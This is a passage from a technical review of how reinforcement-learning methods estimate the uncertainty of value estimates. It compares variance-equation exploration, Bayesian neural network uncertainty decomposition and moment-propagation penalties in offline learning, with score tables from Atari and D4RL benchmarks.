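Both papers point out that making a separate copy of each state for every step removes revisits from a task with a fixed number of steps. The mathematics is then correct, but each copy has its own unknown probability, so the errors at different steps average out. This suits a plant whose behaviour differs from step to step in unrelated ways, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty about a machine with one fixed trip probability.

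Luis and colleagues acknowledge that their tabular method violates the no-revisit assumption and that the equation can then produce negative variances, so they usually set negative local terms to zero.

They tested the method on two grids, using the variance to encourage exploration. DeepSea is a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step, so it can't revisit a state within an episode, and it has to choose "right" every time to find the only large reward. Over 1,000 episodes and five repetitions, the agent using the exact equation found the reward soonest and lost the least reward on all grid sizes. It clearly did better than with Zhou and co-workers' bound, so the sharper estimate was useful in a task that satisfies the assumptions.

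In the other task, the agent moves through seven connected rooms and can revisit states. The exact equation again lost the least reward, and the direct spread of the sampled values did much worse. Luis and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger variance estimates from the direct spread. But when the agent can revisit states, the larger estimate may well be more accurate, as it is in the one-state example. A smaller bonus stops exploration sooner, which helps if the agent has already seen enough, so success on this task is not evidence that the equation measures the variance correctly.

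### Learning the variance with a network

O'Donoghue and colleagues took their equation to Atari video games, where the state is a screen image and counting visits is impossible. They started from DQN, a neural network that learns one Q-value per action from the screen. The last layer of such a network is linear, so its inputs can serve as the features $\phi$ of the linear method. For each action they used the local term

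$$\nu(s,a)\propto\phi(s)^T(\Phi_a^T\Phi_a)^{-1}\phi(s),$$

where $\Phi_a$ holds the features of all screens on which the agent took action $a$. It uses the same kind of inverse matrix as the 2008 sketch. O'Donoghue and colleagues avoided the missing prior by treating the regression targets as independent with equal variance. With one feature per state, the expression becomes one over the number of visits.

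A small extra output on the network is trained to predict $u$, the solution of the variance equation, using targets $\nu+\gamma^2u'$, where $u'$ is the network's output for the next state and action. For each action, the agent draws a random number from a standard normal distribution, multiplies it by $\sqrt u$ and a constant, and adds the product to the Q-value. It then takes the action with the highest total. This makes the agent choose actions with uncertain values more often than it otherwise would. The extra output slowed the program by only about 10 per cent.

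The researchers trained each agent three times on each of 57 games. DQN explores by occasionally taking a random action. The multi-step version in the table passes uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time.

| Agent | Median score, human = 100 | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with a bonus added to the reward | 77 | 24 |
| DQN with the variance equation, one step | 95 | 26 |
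| DQN with the variance equation, multi-step | 126 | 35 |

The agents with the variance equation explored much better than the agent that relied on random actions. The comparison with the bonus agent is harder to interpret, because that agent also took random actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the network version a heuristic, because games revisit states, the policy keeps changing during training, and nobody can compute the local term exactly. The scores show that $u$ is useful for exploration, but they don't test whether it is close to a variance.

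Luis and colleagues trained a similar network for continuous control. It learned from an ensemble of separately trained networks that each predict the next state, and from one value network, or critic, for each of them. On a swinging pendulum with a rare reward, their equation gave the most robust results across three noise levels. Averaging the critics, with no bonus for uncertainty, was a strong baseline both there and on three simulated walking tasks, where the equation brought only some improvement.

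The later paper *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) explains why the exact theory was hard to use with networks. The local term measures how much the average value differs between the next states the models predict. If the models make similar predictions, or the average value is nearly constant around those states, the term is tiny even when the critics' estimates differ widely. In many tasks it was around 0.001, too small for a network to learn from.

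They replaced it with the disagreement itself, the variance of the critics' values for the same state and action. The critics' values already cover the whole future, so the recursion counts uncertainty more than once when it adds up their variances along the path. For the repeating state, this would give an error bar of 2.7 instead of 1.79. This deliberate overestimate gave the best overall results on six exploration tasks, even though the earlier paper had argued that overestimates make exploration inefficient. With networks, having a strong and learnable signal seems to have mattered more than having an exact one.

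### Separating noise from ignorance in simulated runs

Udluft, who co-invented the 2008 method, later worked on neural models that separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) cites the 2008 paper and proposes an objective that reduces the effect of model bias in noisy systems. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller account.

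A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. In this model, it also receives a random input, the latent variable, which represents disturbances that the measurements do not explain. The distribution over weights represents model uncertainty, while the latent variable and output noise represent inherent randomness. To simulate a plant, an engineer can draw one set of weights, keep it for a whole run, and draw a new disturbance at every step. The engineer can then estimate the inherent randomness from how much results vary between runs with the same weights, and the model uncertainty from how much average results vary between sets of weights.

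Suppose three sets of weights give average returns of 4, 6 and 8, and single runs vary around each average with a standard deviation of 3. The variance from noise is 9, and the variance from uncertainty about the weights is 2.7. Because the weights stay fixed during a run, this calculation includes the full effect of an error that recurs at every step, so it handles revisited states correctly.

Depeweg and colleagues use the split in a criterion for choosing policies that treats aversion to model bias and aversion to noise as separate components. The performance limit $Q-\xi\sigma Q$ penalises only the model's uncertainty, whereas an engineer can use this criterion to also avoid a policy that is well understood but erratic. They report that the split helped both in choosing policies and in deciding which data to collect.

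The accuracy of the split depends on the training method. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) points out that such a network can fit the same data in more than one way, by changing its weights or the disturbances it infers. The paper compares several training methods with a slow but more reliable sampling method. A common fast approximation reproduced the training data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately, an error that checking only the model's predictions would not reveal.

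### Passing means and variances through the value network

*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) comes closest to the original idea of calculating error bars instead of sampling them. Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from a fixed log, the situation for which Siemens developed the 2008 method. A learned model predicts the next state as a normal distribution, and a neural network computes the value of that state. The problem is to determine how uncertain this value is.

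Their algorithm, MOMBO, takes the mean and variance through the network layer by layer. A linear layer with weights $\theta$ turns means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ into

$$\mu_{out}=\theta^T\mu,\qquad \sigma^2_{out}=(\theta^2)^T\sigma^2,$$

where the square applies to each weight separately. Between the linear layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. For a normal input, exact formulas give the mean and variance after this step, and the algorithm treats the result as normal again. An input with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, for example, comes out with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.41. First-order error propagation would report no uncertainty at all, because the function is flat at −0.5.

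The rule for linear layers uses the same approximation as DUIPI. It squares each weight and ignores covariances, because Akgül and colleagues think tracking them takes too much computation for what it adds. In a network, the rule can underestimate or overestimate the uncertainty, because weights can be negative. Suppose two units carry the same quantity, with an error bar of 1. The rule gives their average an error bar of 0.71 when it should be 1, and gives their difference an error bar of 1.41 even though the difference is always zero.

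The Bellman target then subtracts a multiple of the error bar:

$$r+\gamma\,\mu_{Q}(s')-\beta\,\gamma\,\sigma_{Q}(s').$$

This is close to DUIPI-QM with a positive $\xi$, the case that Hans and Udluft left open. The resulting value is also not the expected return of any policy.

Akgül and colleagues compared MOMBO with two other methods, MOPO and MOBILE. MOPO penalises the spread of the predicted next state, regardless of that state's value. MOBILE draws ten possible next states, passes each through the value network, and penalises the spread of the results. The tests used twelve data sets from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated running and hopping robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

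Replacing samples with a calculation sped up learning but did not improve the final policies. MOMBO's average score over the whole course of training was 70.5, compared with 67.7 for MOBILE and 57.5 for MOPO, while its average final score was 79.5, compared with 79.8 for MOBILE. On a harder collection, in which expert or medium-skilled runs made up only 1 per cent of the data and all methods used the same penalty strength, MOMBO scored 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9.

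They also checked whether the penalties were large enough. A theorem by Jin and co-workers limits how far such a policy can fall short of the best one if the penalty is at least as large as the error of the Bellman target at every state and action. Averaged over the twelve data sets, the penalty was large enough at 41 per cent of the tested points with MOMBO, 33 per cent with MOBILE and 6 per cent with MOPO. The policies work, but the theorem does not guarantee their performance. Akgül and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for MOMBO than for sampling. They concede that they derived the limit for sampling themselves, and that the proofs assume normally distributed Q-values.

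### Do better error bars give better offline policies?

Luis and colleagues applied QU-SAC, their overestimating version of the variance equation, to the same twelve D4RL data sets, with a negative weight on the error bar. The table combines the average scores from the two papers. Training lengths differed, so gaps of a few points between the columns mean little.

| Method | Source of caution | Luis and colleagues | Akgül and colleagues |
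|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Spread of the next state | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| COMBO | Cautious training, no uncertainty estimate | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | A model trained to make the policy look bad | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| QU-SAC | Variance equation | 70.2 | – |
| CBOP | Bayesian estimate from many return forecasts | 79.3 | – |
| MOBILE | Sampled spread of the Bellman target | – | 79.8 |
| MOMBO | Calculated spread of the Bellman target | – | 79.5 |

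The variance equation did only slightly better than two methods that estimate no uncertainty. Scores also depend heavily on the implementation. MOPO scored 66.8 in Luis and colleagues' own implementation, but averaged 49.4 in earlier published results. This difference is larger than the gap between the variance equation and the best method in their comparison.

The three best methods all measure uncertainty about values rather than states. This is consistent with the derivative in the original method, where an error in a transition matters only if the possible next states have different values. But MOBILE's average advantage over MOPO is less certain than it appears, because two hopping tasks account for more than half of it, and MOPO's results on both varied by about 40 points between four repetitions.

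QU-SAC's one clear success is that it doesn't need a crude precaution common in offline methods, which is to train several critics and use the lowest of their values. Without this precaution, QU-SAC worked far better than the alternatives on the hopping tasks. Over all twelve data sets, it scored 70.4 without the precaution and 70.2 with it. A good enough variance estimate can evidently replace taking the lowest value, although it doesn't beat the best methods that use other means.

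By 2026, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty had become standard practice in offline learning. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form $\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty. RaMDP's penalty has this form, with $u$ equal to one over the square root of the number of visits. Sources disagree on what $u$ measures for a network. The overview describes MOPO-style penalties as ensemble disagreement, which is model uncertainty. Luis and colleagues write that MOPO uses the largest noise level predicted by any model in the ensemble, which is inherent randomness.

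*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties in both ways, and that the variance of an ensemble of probabilistic models mixes the two. Mixing them matters little on D4RL's simulated robots, whose physics has no random disturbances. It would matter in a noisy system, because a penalty on noise does not shrink as the dataset grows. The same paper shows that subtracting a penalty amounts to solving a softened robust MDP, in which the uncertainty set limits the average error along the policy's own path. The penalty therefore counts only model errors in states the policy visits.

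Other recent papers represent the critics' uncertainty in different ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the spread of critics trained on resampled data as the penalty, and identifies heavy computation as the main drawback of a plain ensemble. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against taking the lowest value from an ensemble because this ignores correlations between actions. Its algorithm, ERSAC, uses one uncertainty set for the values of all actions together. The off-diagonal entries of the 2008 covariance matrix also contain this kind of information about correlations, which separate error bars for each action cannot represent. A single specially built network can produce ERSAC's uncertainty set without an ensemble.
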